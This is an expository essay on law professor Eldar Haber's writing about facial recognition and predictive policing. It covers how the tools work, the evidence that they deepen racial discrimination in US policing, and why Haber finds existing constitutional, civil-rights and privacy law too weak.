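# Eldar Haber on predictive policing and algorithmic law enforcement

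## Haber's writing on police algorithms and the tools it concerns

Predictive policing uses data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. Facial recognition, a different police tool, identifies unknown people from images of their faces. Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa in Israel, writes about how such technologies change criminal law and the lives of the people police watch most closely. In *Racial Recognition* (2021), his fullest treatment of the subject, he argues that facial recognition software can deepen the racial discrimination already present in policing in the United States.

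### Forecasting crime and identifying suspects

Some predictive policing programmes forecast where crimes are likely to happen. The American law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2017), in *Policing Predictive Policing*, gives the example of Santa Cruz, California, where police ran an algorithm on about eight years of data on car and home burglaries. Each day the algorithm listed likely locations for new crimes, without naming anyone, and officers went there when they were not answering calls. The programme was based on the theory that certain features of a street make certain crimes likely there, and that a visible patrol can deter offenders.

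Other programmes make forecasts about individual people. In Chicago, analysts mapped the links between friends, gangs and enemies to identify those most likely to shoot someone or be shot, aiming to reach them before the violence happened. The police chief of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, said in 2013 that the department was "not just looking for crime" but "looking for people", and that it could name its top 300 offenders.

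Ferguson was describing the years when American police departments first bought these systems, not current practice. He noticed that police began with burglary and car theft, whose patterns researchers had studied fairly rigorously. They then applied the method to violent crime without equivalent studies, and later moved from forecasting places to forecasting people. He found it far more troubling to forecast who will commit a crime than where a burglary will happen.

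Police also use algorithms to identify suspects, usually after a crime, when they have a picture or a recording but no name. The FBI's FACE Services unit, for example, can compare a photograph of an unknown person with driving-licence photos and state mugshots. A match is already right or wrong at the time of the search, because the person on the licence either is or is not the person in the photograph, whereas a forecast concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Even later it may be impossible to check, because if a patrol scares off a burglar, nobody can tell whether there would have been a burglary.

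Aronson, Feldman and Lobel's *Behavioral Recognition Technology* (2026) makes much the same distinction between facial recognition, which establishes who a person is, and software that predicts what a person is likely to do. It focuses mainly on how regulators, such as the American tax and environmental agencies, use the predictive kind. Their label for predictive software is confusingly close to Haber's umbrella term, "recognition technology". Haber uses that term for software that identifies people by face, voice, iris, gait or gesture, and extends it to tattoos, clothing and shoes.

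One set of cameras can serve both purposes. Police who use a camera system to look for wanted people could also load it with the faces of people whom an algorithm has marked as likely offenders, and so use it to act on a prediction. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, objected to an Israeli draft law on police facial recognition partly because it did not distinguish between preventing crime, investigating it, doing research and predictive policing.

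### How a facial recognition search works

Airport passport checks use facial verification, in which software compares a traveller's face with one stored picture. Police searches use identification, which compares one face with thousands or millions of others and makes a chance resemblance far more likely.

The search starts with a probe photo, the image of the unknown suspect. It may be a still from a shop's security camera or an officer's body camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents it. Some systems measure the distance between features such as the eyes and the nose. Others use details of skin and shadow, or treat the face as a whole.

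The software then compares the template with those in a database. In the United States this may be a collection of mugshots, such as the one the FBI has searched since 2011 through its Next Generation Identification system. It may also be a collection of licence photos, which includes people the police have never arrested. By 2016, according to reports that Haber cites in *Racial Recognition*, police could search photographs of roughly half of American adults. Private companies have since offered much larger collections. Clearview AI, an American firm, copied billions of pictures from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other sites and let police departments search them.

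The comparison database is easy to confuse with the training data, the example faces from which the software learned to build templates. Perritt (2022), in *Defending Face-Recognition Technology (and Defending Against It)*, treats the two under separate headings. Flaws in them have different effects. The software gets worse at telling faces of a certain kind apart if the training data contain few of them, while a person missing from the comparison database can never come up in a search, guilty or not.

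The software scores how closely the probe photo resembles each stored face and returns a list of candidates, best score first. The score measures likeness, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. If the culprit is not in the database, the face at the top of the list belongs to an innocent person. Operators can set a minimum score for candidates, and raising it reduces the number of wrong candidates but also makes the software miss more of the right ones.

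An officer or a trained examiner then reviews the list of candidates, picks one or none, and should look for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. Haber regards the output of these systems as only a suggestion. He also points out that human judgement enters twice, first when someone chooses whom to search for and again when someone, possibly the same officer, decides what to make of the result.

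A search after a crime compares one unknown face with many known people, whereas in live scanning, cameras capture every face in a crowd and software checks each against a list of people the police want to find. Haber's early American example is the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, where police scanned for people with outstanding warrants. He also mentions London and Detroit. Detroit has reportedly combined facial recognition with a network of more than seven hundred high-definition cameras.

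Live scanning and later searches of stored photographs can use much the same equipment. According to a client note by the law firm Pearl Cohen, an Israeli bill of 2023 covered systems that would let police either enter the identities of wanted people in advance and track them in real time, or search photographs the system had already taken. The two uses differ in who is examined, because live scanning takes in everyone who walks past. Haber treats live scanning as surveillance, and *Racial Recognition* is mainly about the search for a particular suspect.

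### Haber's periods of policing

Haber places these tools in a history of American police technology with four periods and perhaps a fifth. He takes the first three from earlier writers. In the Political Era, from about 1840 to 1920, officers acquired the nightstick and Colt's multi-shot pistol and began to tap telegraph and telephone lines. The Professional Model Era, which ran to about 1970, brought the polygraph, crime laboratories, fingerprint classification and cars with two-way radios. Towards its end the FBI set up the National Crime Information Center, which gave many departments their first connection to a computer. The Community Policing Era began in the 1970s with computer-assisted dispatch and the 911 emergency number, and officers also acquired tasers and soft body armour.

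Haber adds Digital Policing to these periods. He dates it from the early 1990s, when the public internet arrived, and associates it with large stores of data, constant connection and artificial intelligence. He places predictive policing here, at the end of a list of examples that also includes licence-plate readers, body-worn cameras, drones and gunshot detectors. He gives it half a sentence, writing that police use AI to work more efficiently and more proactively. Facial recognition belongs to the same period, but efforts to identify people by their bodies are much older. American police were classifying suspects by physical type as early as 1888, and the FBI began using fingerprint readers in 1975.

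Haber says that current police practice could still fall within the Community Policing Era, so his fourth period overlaps with the third despite their dates. The names he borrows for the earlier periods describe how police forces organised themselves and dealt with the public, while his own name for the fourth describes their equipment.

Ferguson tells the history of prediction differently, starting in the late 1920s, when sociologists in Chicago tried to work out which prisoners would reoffend on parole. He sees predictive policing as the latest step in a long attempt to run criminal justice on statistics, now with computers. Haber's timeline is less informative about prediction itself, but it shows that forecasting and facial recognition both depend on records and sensors that police forces built up in the same few decades, often for other purposes.

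The possible fifth period is Autonomous Policing, in which robots would partly or fully enforce the law. Haber thinks it might come within our lifetimes and sees early signs in the automation of armies. Writing in 2021, he did not think it had begun, and he cited driverless cars as a technology that was still far from what had been promised.

### What Haber has written

Haber worked in another area of criminal law before writing about police algorithms. The University of Haifa lists a 2009 student paper of his on online advertising and privacy, but his first articles in American law journals, from 2011 and 2012, are about online copyright. His book *Criminal Copyright* was published in 2018. By 2019 he was writing about privacy and internet-connected devices, including children's toys. He now co-directs the university's Center for Law & Technology.

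Haber's work on policing covers some tools more fully than others. *Racial Recognition*, published in the *Cardozo Law Review* in December 2021, is a long article in English about identification. It includes predictive policing in a list of digital tools and otherwise mentions it chiefly to note that police have used it disproportionately against communities they already over-police. The article offers no general theory of forecasting, and its arguments do not automatically apply to predictive policing. For example, an argument about false matches has no direct counterpart in a system that sends patrols to a street corner.

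Haber and Rotem Kadosh-Nussbaum published a Hebrew article, titled *Facial Recognition in Predictive Policing* in English, in the *Bar Ilan Law Review* in 2023. Haber has also written about related problems. *The Wiretapping of Things* (2019) concerns surveillance through connected devices, and *Bias Notification Duty* (2024), written with Shai Stern, proposes requiring companies to report algorithmic bias when they discover it.

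### RecodingJustice

Haber's current project, RecodingJustice, moves from recognition technology to generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. The European Research Council awarded him a grant for the project in 2025. The Haifa Center for Law & Technology reported in *New Grant* that the award was about €2 million over five years.

So far RecodingJustice is a research plan. According to CORDIS's *How generative AI is changing criminal justice*, an entry in the European Commission's database of funded projects, the study will compare Brazil, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. It will cover the whole criminal process, from crime prevention through investigation and trial to prison and rehabilitation. Possible cases include police officers using AI to draft reports, judges asking it for guidance on sentences, and algorithms that predict how prisoners will behave.

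The plan covers the familiar concerns about bias, opacity and lack of accountability and adds new ones, including hallucination, where the software states something false as fact, and large-scale manipulation. An examiner can compare a facial recognition candidate's picture with the probe photo, but a hallucinated detail in a police report may read exactly like a true one and could reach the prosecutor and then the judge before anyone checked it.

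RecodingJustice will also study both the official and the informal use of AI in the justice system. Institutions adopt some tools officially, under rules that Haber already considers inadequate. Officers, lawyers and judges also use chatbots informally, and CORDIS describes these uses as operating largely "under the radar", which will make them hard to study and regulate. Haber discussed a smaller version of this problem in *Racial Recognition*, where he wrote about PimEyes, a website where anyone can upload a photograph and search for the same face across the internet. He thought a law could forbid police officers to use it, but that it would be very hard to prove that an officer had.

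## How Haber says police algorithms deepen racial discrimination

Haber uses the term "racial recognition" for what happens when police forces with a history of racial bias search for suspects using software and photographs that are also biased. He does not think technology is inherently racist. In *Racial Recognition* he argues that people introduce bias when they write the software, choose the faces it learns from, fill the database it searches, decide where to put cameras and whom to look for, and interpret the results. Bias from one step can add to bias at the next.

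Haber's formal definition is slightly different, covering any use of race, ethnicity or national origin as a factor in police work with recognition technology. Taken literally, it excludes software that makes more mistakes with Black faces if nobody involved considered race, even though such software is one of his main examples. The term therefore works better as a description of unequal results than of intentions.

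### Developers and training data

Haber starts with the people who write the software, often white American men. He mentions the cross-race effect, the tendency to recognise faces of one's own racial group more easily, and suggests that developers can unintentionally pass such weaknesses on to their products. He cites products that failed publicly, such as early Hewlett-Packard face-tracking webcams that did not detect Black people. These failures do not show that the developers' race was the cause, and Haber offers no comparison between diverse and uniform teams.

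A more direct explanation is that white men's faces are over-represented in the training data. Haber adds that databases often hold lower-quality photographs of Black people, which could cause mistakes even in well-trained software.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, Berk (2020) reports growing evidence that flawed data are the main source of inaccuracy and unfairness in criminal justice algorithms. In his view, people often blame an algorithm for mistakes that somebody made before or after it ran. Berk writes mostly about forecasting, but his review supports Haber's point about data more than Haber's point about developers.

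### How often the software is wrong

Haber's best-known evidence is a 2018 test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The testers compared photos of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). According to the ACLU of Northern California, the testers used Amazon's default settings and had an independent expert verify the results.

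The software falsely matched 28 members, just over 5% of Congress, because it made so many comparisons. Checking 535 faces against 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, and only about one in every 480,000 wrongly matched a member. A stricter minimum score would have reduced the number of false matches.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, according to *Fly in the Face of Bias* (2021), while people of colour held only about a fifth of the seats. The test produced just 28 false matches, which is enough to show there was a problem but too few to measure the racial gap precisely.

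The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government body, has tested facial recognition software from many companies. Many systems falsely identified Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, according to a summary by the Type Media Center (2023). Lee told a hearing on police use of the technology that false-match rates in the tests on American mugshots were highest among Black, Asian and Indigenous people (*Statement of Bertram Lee*). Haber notes that NIST also found more errors for women than for men, and for older adults than for middle-aged ones.

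The range is wide because algorithms differ, and a police department's own software may be better or worse than most. NIST obtained the 10-to-100 range from one-to-one comparisons, like those at passport gates, so it does not directly apply to a search of a whole database. Lee also says that some programs misclassified Black women nearly 35% of the time. Those programs sorted faces into categories instead of matching one face with another, so this isn't the error rate of a police search either.

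These results describe software from before 2021. Haber expected accuracy to improve, depending on factors such as lighting, camera angle and picture quality. He also thinks the police would use even unbiased software unequally, so his argument does not rest on accuracy alone.

### Whose faces the police can search

African Americans are overrepresented in police mugshots. They make up 14% of the US population, but in 2019 they accounted for 36% of arrests for serious violent crimes and 30% of arrests for property crimes, according to The Sentencing Project's *One in Five*. The Sentencing Project links part of this difference to concentrated poverty, which raises the rates of some crimes, whereas Haber puts more weight on biased policing. Anyone whose photograph stays in a mugshot database can come up in later searches, whatever the reason for the arrest.

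In a hypothetical city, 200,000 residents belong to group A and 800,000 to group B. The mugshot database holds one photograph each of 40,000 people from A and 60,000 from B, or 20% of A and 7.5% of B. If the software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons for both groups, each search produces on average 0.4 false matches in A and 0.6 in B. Because B has four times as many residents, a resident of A is about 2.7 times as likely to be falsely matched as a resident of B.

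Now suppose the software makes ten times as many errors with faces from A. The expected number of false matches in A rises from 0.4 to 4 per search, and the ratio between the two risks rises to about 27. The inequality in the database multiplies the inequality in the software:

Ratio of risks = (20% ÷ 7.5%) × (error rate for A ÷ error rate for B)

Making the software equally accurate for both groups would still leave a ratio of 2.7, down from 27. This supports Haber's claim that accuracy is only part of the problem, although in this city it is the larger part. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people are affected. If the error rate then fell a hundredfold for both groups, someone in A would still run 2.7 times the risk, but false matches would fall from one per search to one per hundred searches.

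Even if the software made no mistakes, thieves from A would be more likely to be caught than thieves from B. If thieves were no more likely than their neighbours to be in the database, a search could identify 20% of the thieves from A but only 7.5% of those from B.

Haber recognises that the disadvantage to Black people depends on which database police search. He thinks it may be smaller when police search pictures copied from the internet, because Black people generally appear less often online.

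### Cameras and the choice of suspects

Haber argues that decisions about where to install cameras and where officers with body cameras patrol affect whose pictures the police can use in searches. This is plausible, but he gives no figures comparing the number of cameras in Black and white neighbourhoods. The police also don't make all these decisions alone. Detroit's camera network, Project Green Light, grew as businesses joined it, and Roennecke (2025) counts 837 taking part by October 2022, up from 669 in 2020.

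Haber reports that 97% of the Detroit police's facial recognition requests concerned Black people, a figure the department disclosed in a weekly public report. Nearly four-fifths of Detroit's residents are Black, so a high figure is less surprising there than in most American cities. Per person, though, the searches still concerned Black people about nine times as often as everyone else. Haber doesn't compare the searches with all the crimes for which police had a usable picture, which would be necessary to find out whether officers chose unfairly whom to search for.

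The choice of suspects can matter as much as the database. Suppose that in the invented city the software is equally accurate for both groups, and every false match comes from the same group as the person in the probe photo. If police search equally often for suspects from A and B, a resident of A is 2.7 times as likely to be falsely matched as a resident of B, as before. If four in five searches are for suspects from A, a resident of A is about 11 times as likely to be falsely matched.

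### Predictive policing and biased records

Among other examples of unequal policing, Haber briefly says that police have used predictive policing disproportionately against over-policed communities. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) explain how this could happen in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*. They found that police in many jurisdictions had built forecasting systems on data from periods of documented racial bias and sometimes unlawful conduct. Officers may record more crime where they patrol more, and software that learns from those records can send them back to the same streets.

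Richardson and her co-authors establish that biased policing produced some of the data. They infer from this a risk that the forecasts then sent officers to the wrong places. PredPol is a widely used program adapted from a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, its critics also expected it to send officers to the neighbourhoods of people of colour that they had always patrolled, but the company repeatedly rejected the criticism.

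Haber also mentions COMPAS, a program that forecasts whether offenders will commit further crimes and that some American courts use in sentencing. He regards its bias against Black people as proven. Berk disagrees, arguing that the best-known critique took too narrow a view of racial bias and overlooked the trade-offs between different kinds of unfairness. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect forecast generally can't both give a score the same meaning in each group and wrongly label equal shares of each as dangerous. People looking at the same results can therefore disagree about whether the program is biased, depending on which of these they think matters more.

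### From a match to an arrest

Haber fears that a racist officer could use a match to justify action against someone he already wanted to pursue. He also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, which can affect even officers who have no racial prejudice. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* describes the arrest of a 51-year-old man after a search returned a "93 percent match". Prosecutors filed no charges. Someone who doesn't know that the score measures likeness can easily take 93% to mean that he was almost certainly the culprit.

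Haber mentions the wrongful arrests of two Black men in Detroit. One of them, Robert Williams, spent thirty hours in custody. According to Levendowski (2022), officers let him take a good look at the blurry picture that led to his arrest only after he had spent a night in jail. Haber dates the arrest to June 2020, when *The New York Times* reported it, but it happened earlier. His statement that police misidentified the second man "a few days later" also seems to be based on the dates of the news coverage.

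The second man appears to be Michael Oliver, whom police accused of breaking a teacher's phone. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* explains that the teacher had named a former student as the culprit, but police dropped that lead without interviewing any students when a search suggested Oliver. Unlike the culprit, Oliver had tattoos on his arms and above one eyebrow. Prosecutors pursued the case for months, insisting that he could have got the tattoos after the incident.

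More wrongful arrests involving facial recognition have come to light since Haber wrote. In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven in the United States, nearly all of Black people. A *Washington Post* investigation found at least eight, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the number at nine or more as of March 2026, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports at least fourteen. These are all minimum figures, since police often do not have to disclose that they used the software.

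After three wrongful arrests and a legal settlement in 2024, Detroit police now run 91% fewer facial recognition searches than in 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

### The comparison with human error

Witnesses also pick out innocent people, and did so long before police had facial recognition, so the number of wrongful arrests alone can't show whether the software has made policing worse. Perritt expects facial recognition to identify more criminals while reducing wrongful accusations. He thinks defendants should be able to challenge a computer match in court the same way they challenge an eyewitness's identification. He accepts that an innocent person can suffer greatly before being cleared, but says this is true of anyone falsely accused, with or without the software.

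In *A Truth Serum for Your Personal Perspective on Facial Recognition Software*, Rudin and Bushway (2021) likewise find the evidence more complex than much of the public debate suggests. Huq (2019) proposes judging algorithmic policing by the net burden it places on a racial minority. By that standard, a biased program could still be an improvement if it replaced a practice that burdened that minority more.

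But police often use facial recognition together with eyewitnesses, not instead of them. A search can pick out an innocent person because he looks like the culprit. Police then show his photograph to a witness, who may choose it for the same reason. The two identifications seem to confirm each other, but both rest on the same resemblance. Inquest adds that witnesses may be less careful if they believe technology has already found the right person.

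This is how police came to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in Detroit. In a case near St. Louis, software returned Christopher Gatlin as a possible match for a blurry picture of a man in a surgical mask and a hood. The victim, a security guard, first chose somebody else from the photographs. The detective encouraged him to think again and told him to cover the tops of the heads with his hand. The guard then picked Gatlin. The detective was to blame for much of this, but Gatlin had no apparent connection with the crime, and his photograph was in the case because of the search.

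There isn't enough evidence to say whether police make more or fewer wrongful arrests with facial recognition than without it. Fourteen wrongful arrests are known, and Clearview AI said in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for American police, but comparing these numbers doesn't give a reliable error rate because many searches never lead to an arrest and nobody knows how many mistakes have stayed hidden. A useful study would compare similar investigations with and without facial recognition and count the wrongful arrests in each racial group.

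Haber does not make this comparison, though he concedes that the technology has benefits. It could help police find missing children, rescue trafficking victims, or identify a suspect when the victim cannot because of Alzheimer's disease. He also accepts that automated comparisons might reduce the influence of officers' prejudices.

His stronger reply to Perritt is that more accurate software would make it easier for police to identify protesters. Police in Miami and New York used facial recognition to track down Black Lives Matter activists, and Baltimore police reportedly identified protesters by linking their pictures to their social media profiles.

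## Why Haber finds existing law too weak

When Haber wrote in 2021, the United States had no federal law specifically on police use of recognition technology. He therefore examined more general laws on speech, privacy and discrimination, and concluded that they place few limits on a facial recognition search.

Suppose a shop's camera films a thief and a city detective submits a still to the software. The software returns the licence photo of a man who has never been in the shop, and the police arrest him. Haber's analysis suggests that the man would struggle to challenge the search under almost any of these laws.

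### Free speech

The First Amendment protects speech and association, including anonymous speech. Haber worries that people will avoid political or religious gatherings if police can later identify them by their faces. But identifying someone does not in itself violate the First Amendment, and even surveillance of people as they speak may not. The man in the example wasn't protesting or speaking, so he has no First Amendment claim.

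A protester's First Amendment claim could fail too. Suppose officers photograph a march against police violence, run face searches on the photos, and arrest a marcher who has an outstanding warrant for theft. She may believe they were punishing her for marching. Haber explains that probable cause generally defeats a claim of retaliatory arrest, and here the warrant supplies it. He thinks the First Amendment would be more useful against live scanning of crowds.

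### The Fourth Amendment, from photo to algorithm

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Under the modern test, which comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society considers reasonable. They usually need a warrant for a search, but not for conduct that doesn't count as one. Haber applies the *Katz* test to each part of a facial recognition search.

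Haber starts with the probe photo. People show their faces to everyone when they go out in public, where anyone, including a police officer, may generally photograph them. He accepts that courts might see this differently once cameras and sensors fill public places, but in 2021 he saw little legal protection for a picture taken in public.

Haber next considers the comparison database. Police can generally search their own mugshots, and they can search licence photos unless state law forbids it. For pictures held by private companies, Haber relies on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others. He allows a possible exception if the search reveals more than a name, such as where someone took a photograph, because people may not know that the file contains this information.

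Clearview AI is a harder case for Haber. It probably broke the rules of the websites it copied pictures from, and users had agreed to share their pictures only under those rules. He still thinks this is a problem for contract law and other laws, not for the Fourth Amendment.

The algorithm itself might make the process a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to detect heat coming from a house, partly because the public did not generally use such devices. Haber points out that anyone can search for a face on PimEyes, so police could argue that they are using an ordinary tool. The objection to police using face searches therefore weakens as companies sell them more widely. However, police may have much better software than the public, and Haber says courts would have to compare the two. *Kyllo* also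 concerned the inside of a home, so it is an imperfect guide to a photograph from a shop.

The man could still challenge his arrest, which is a seizure and requires probable cause. Haber notes that the law tolerates reasonable mistakes and isolated negligence, but not intentional or systemic errors. He doesn't develop this point, though it could help some plaintiffs. If a department knows its software repeatedly misidentifies Black people and keeps arresting people mainly because of the software's matches, it will have a harder time calling each wrongful arrest an isolated mistake.

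The need for individual suspicion also limits what police can do with a forecast. To stop and frisk someone, an officer needs specific facts that point to that person's involvement in a crime. A forecast of burglaries on a street contains no such facts about anyone walking along it. Haber describes the suspicion requirement but does not apply it to predictive policing.

Proving that the officer was racially biased wouldn't help the man much either. The Supreme Court has held that racial bias is irrelevant to whether an otherwise lawful search violates the Fourth Amendment, so complaints about discrimination must rest on other parts of the Constitution.

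### What *Chatrie* changed

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) weakened the third-party doctrine after Haber wrote. The case began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Police had footage of an unidentified man who seemed to be talking on a phone. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google sent anonymous records for 19 users, then further records for nine of them, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

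The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search, even though the records covered only about two hours and Google held them. The third-party doctrine grew out of 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, and the Court had already refused to apply it to a phone company's location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Court repeated its two main reasons, that location records reveal much more than a list of dialled numbers and that phone users don't share them in the ordinary sense of wanting somebody else to see them. It also said that users reasonably regard their emails, calendars and photographs on Google's servers as private.

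*Chatrie* weakens Haber's conclusion about private databases, at least for photographs that people keep in private accounts. It less clearly protects pictures posted publicly on Facebook, which Clearview AI copies, because people want others to see them. Someone who posted pictures there could reply that they meant them for friends, not for a company that sells face searches to the police, but *Chatrie* did not settle that argument. The case also did not concern mugshots or licence photos, which governments hold themselves, so it gives little help to the man in the example.

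Legal commentators disagree about how much the *Chatrie* ruling changed. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the Court has discarded the third-party doctrine for many digital services. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) likewise says the doctrine's future for digital information is seriously in doubt. But Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision mainly a modest extension of *Carpenter*. The modest reading seems safer for facial recognition, because the Court relied heavily on what a phone reveals about its owner's movements.

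The Court also distinguished an older case, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police used a beeper to follow a car on public roads. It stressed that a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Police could argue that street cameras are more like the beeper. Laperruque and Ringrose treat as an open question the use of facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest, and acknowledge that the passage about public roads could count against a warrant requirement. They doubt that courts will distinguish between public and private places in this way, since tracking people as they enter and leave a clinic can reveal as much as tracking them inside.

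A network of cameras that follows one face across a city is closer to *Chatrie* than a single search with a shop photo. NACDL, an American association of criminal defence lawyers, thinks lawyers can use the ruling against networks of licence-plate cameras, including those that also recognise people. If courts accept that argument, it would help most in challenges to live surveillance, which Haber largely sets aside.

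In both geofence and facial recognition searches, police also start with a crime and look through records of many people, most of whom they have no reason to suspect. Lawfare groups facial recognition with other tools that examine everyone to find a wrongdoer. The Supreme Court left the lower court to decide whether the *Chatrie* warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled that it was not, partly because it let officers choose which users to investigate further without returning to a magistrate. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. An officer who picks one face from a list of candidates has similar freedom, although *Chatrie* did not address that situation.

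The history of the case supports Haber's view that the public can't wait for the courts. The ruling came seven years after the robbery. By then Google had moved location records from its servers to users' devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, according to NC Criminal Law, because courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant.

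### Equal protection and due process

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states, and therefore city police, to provide due process and the equal protection of the laws. The Fifth Amendment places similar duties on the federal government.

Haber suggests that police may violate due process if they rely on recognition technology without telling the person concerned. A defendant who thinks a witness identified him unaided will question the witness's memory. If he knows that software selected him first, he can also ask how blurred the probe photo was, who else was on the candidate list, and whether the witness chose him only because the software had already put his picture in front of her.

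Haber mentions secrecy only briefly before turning to discrimination, which a plaintiff can challenge under equal protection only by proving both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. A due process complaint about secrecy doesn't require proof that anyone was racist, so it may offer more than Haber's generally bleak conclusion suggests. But it would mainly help people the state prosecutes, because someone arrested and released without charge may never learn why the police suspected them.

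Haber thinks discriminatory effect is easier to prove than intent in an equal protection claim. If the man in the example is Black, he could use tests showing that the software makes more false matches with Black faces. But the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially disproportionate impact is not enough by itself. The man must also show that someone intentionally discriminated against him or his group, and the city can reply that it bought the software to catch thieves.

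Showing that the detective knew about the unequal error rates would not be enough, because acting despite a harmful consequence is different from acting in order to cause it. Broader statistics would not be enough either. Almost all of Detroit's reported searches concerned Black people, but that figure can't show why a particular detective ran a particular search.

In Haber's view, a plaintiff would have to show a racist motive behind an officer's choice of suspect or response to the match. A racist officer is unlikely to admit his reasons and can usually offer others. An officer may also be unaware of his own bias, or trust the computer too much. Even a plaintiff who proves a violation may not receive damages, because qualified immunity often protects officials from paying unless they broke clearly established law.

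### Civil rights statutes

Civil rights statutes could avoid the problem of proving purpose if they prohibited disparate impact, meaning unequal harm from a practice that is neutral on its face. Haber considers the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VI applies to police departments that receive federal money. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin. Haber also lists religion and sex, which appear in other parts of the Act.

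Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. From 1966, Justice Department regulations also prohibited recipients of the department's funding from using methods that had a discriminatory effect. Those regulations could have covered biased facial recognition, or a forecasting program that sent patrols mainly to Black neighbourhoods. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the rule on effects, which left enforcement to the federal government alone.

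The Department of Justice (2025) repealed that rule on 10 December 2025. It argued that the rule went further than the statute and pushed recipients to consider race to even out results. It also removed the word "effect" from a provision about where recipients locate their facilities. A challenger might have tried to apply that provision to police cameras. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed with a similar repeal in June.

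For the man in the example, the repeal changes little, since he could not have enforced the rule himself. The government had not used the rule much either. The Department of Justice describes its own enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, compared with about 5,900 financial awards in 2023 alone. It does not track how many of those investigations and reviews concerned only disparate impact.

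These figures support Haber's complaint that governments rarely use antidiscrimination law to change policing as a whole. The repeal strengthens his case, because a future victim can no longer ask the department to enforce the rule. Plaintiffs can still use data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, as the department accepts, but they must persuade a court that the intent existed.

The other main law Haber considers is the Safe Streets Act of 1968, which he says prohibits police from acting with a racially disparate impact. The Justice Department's repeal covered only its Title VI regulations, but an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing all disparate-impact rules, so federal action under the Safe Streets Act is unlikely for now. The repeal does not affect the disparate-impact laws that some states have.

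Haber thinks even well-enforced civil rights laws would deal with only part of the problem. They could penalise a police department for unequal results without giving anyone access to the algorithm or training data that helped produce those results.

### Privacy statutes

The Privacy Act of 1974 regulates how federal agencies handle personal information. It doesn't apply to state or city police, so it wouldn't cover the detective's search. It also has large gaps for federal searches: the FBI exempted its Next Generation Identification database from parts of the Act, and the Act excludes many foreigners.

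The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the privacy risks of systems that collect or share personal information. Haber finds these assessments useful but weak, and he wants enforceable rules. Agencies do not update the assessments often enough, and an agency can identify a risk in an assessment and still take it.

Illinois has a stronger law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, but it is aimed at private companies. They must inform people and get their written consent before collecting biometric data such as face templates, and they may not profit from the data. This could restrict a company that supplies police with a face database, but it would not stop police from searching their own mugshots. Texas, Arkansas and Washington also have biometric laws, and Haber regards California's general privacy laws as the most comprehensive. A person's protection therefore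 depends partly on where they live and who holds their picture.

These conclusions apply only to the United States. They don't show whether Israel's 2023 bill on police cameras is lawful, and they don't replace the separate argument in Haber's Hebrew article with Rotem Kadosh-Nussbaum.

### Police access to connected devices

Haber had already found older laws inadequate for a different police technology in *The Wiretapping of Things* (2019), which looked at police access to data from internet-connected household and personal devices. Many of these devices contain microphones, cameras or other sensors, and some collect data constantly. They can record what people say at home, where they go and their vital signs.

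Police can obtain data that companies have stored from these devices, which Haber says they had begun to do by 2019. The Stored Communications Act regulates access to stored messages and information about them. Police might also use a device to listen or watch live in someone's living room or bedroom. The federal Wiretap Act regulates live interception. Haber argues that Congress designed these laws for telephones and computers, and that it needs to amend them because they don't properly protect people surrounded by devices that are always on.

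Connected devices could also make recognition technology more powerful. A doorbell camera could supply a photo, or a smart speaker a voice recording, to compare with a database. Haber warned in 2019 that better analysis of stored voices and images might let police do more with such devices.

*Chatrie* may help more here than against a search of mugshots. A recording from someone's bedroom is highly revealing, and the device's owner probably didn't want the manufacturer's staff to listen to it. Both facts fit the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the third-party doctrine. The ruling therefore gives device owners a stronger constitutional argument than they had when Haber wrote, although it concerned phone locations, not household recordings.

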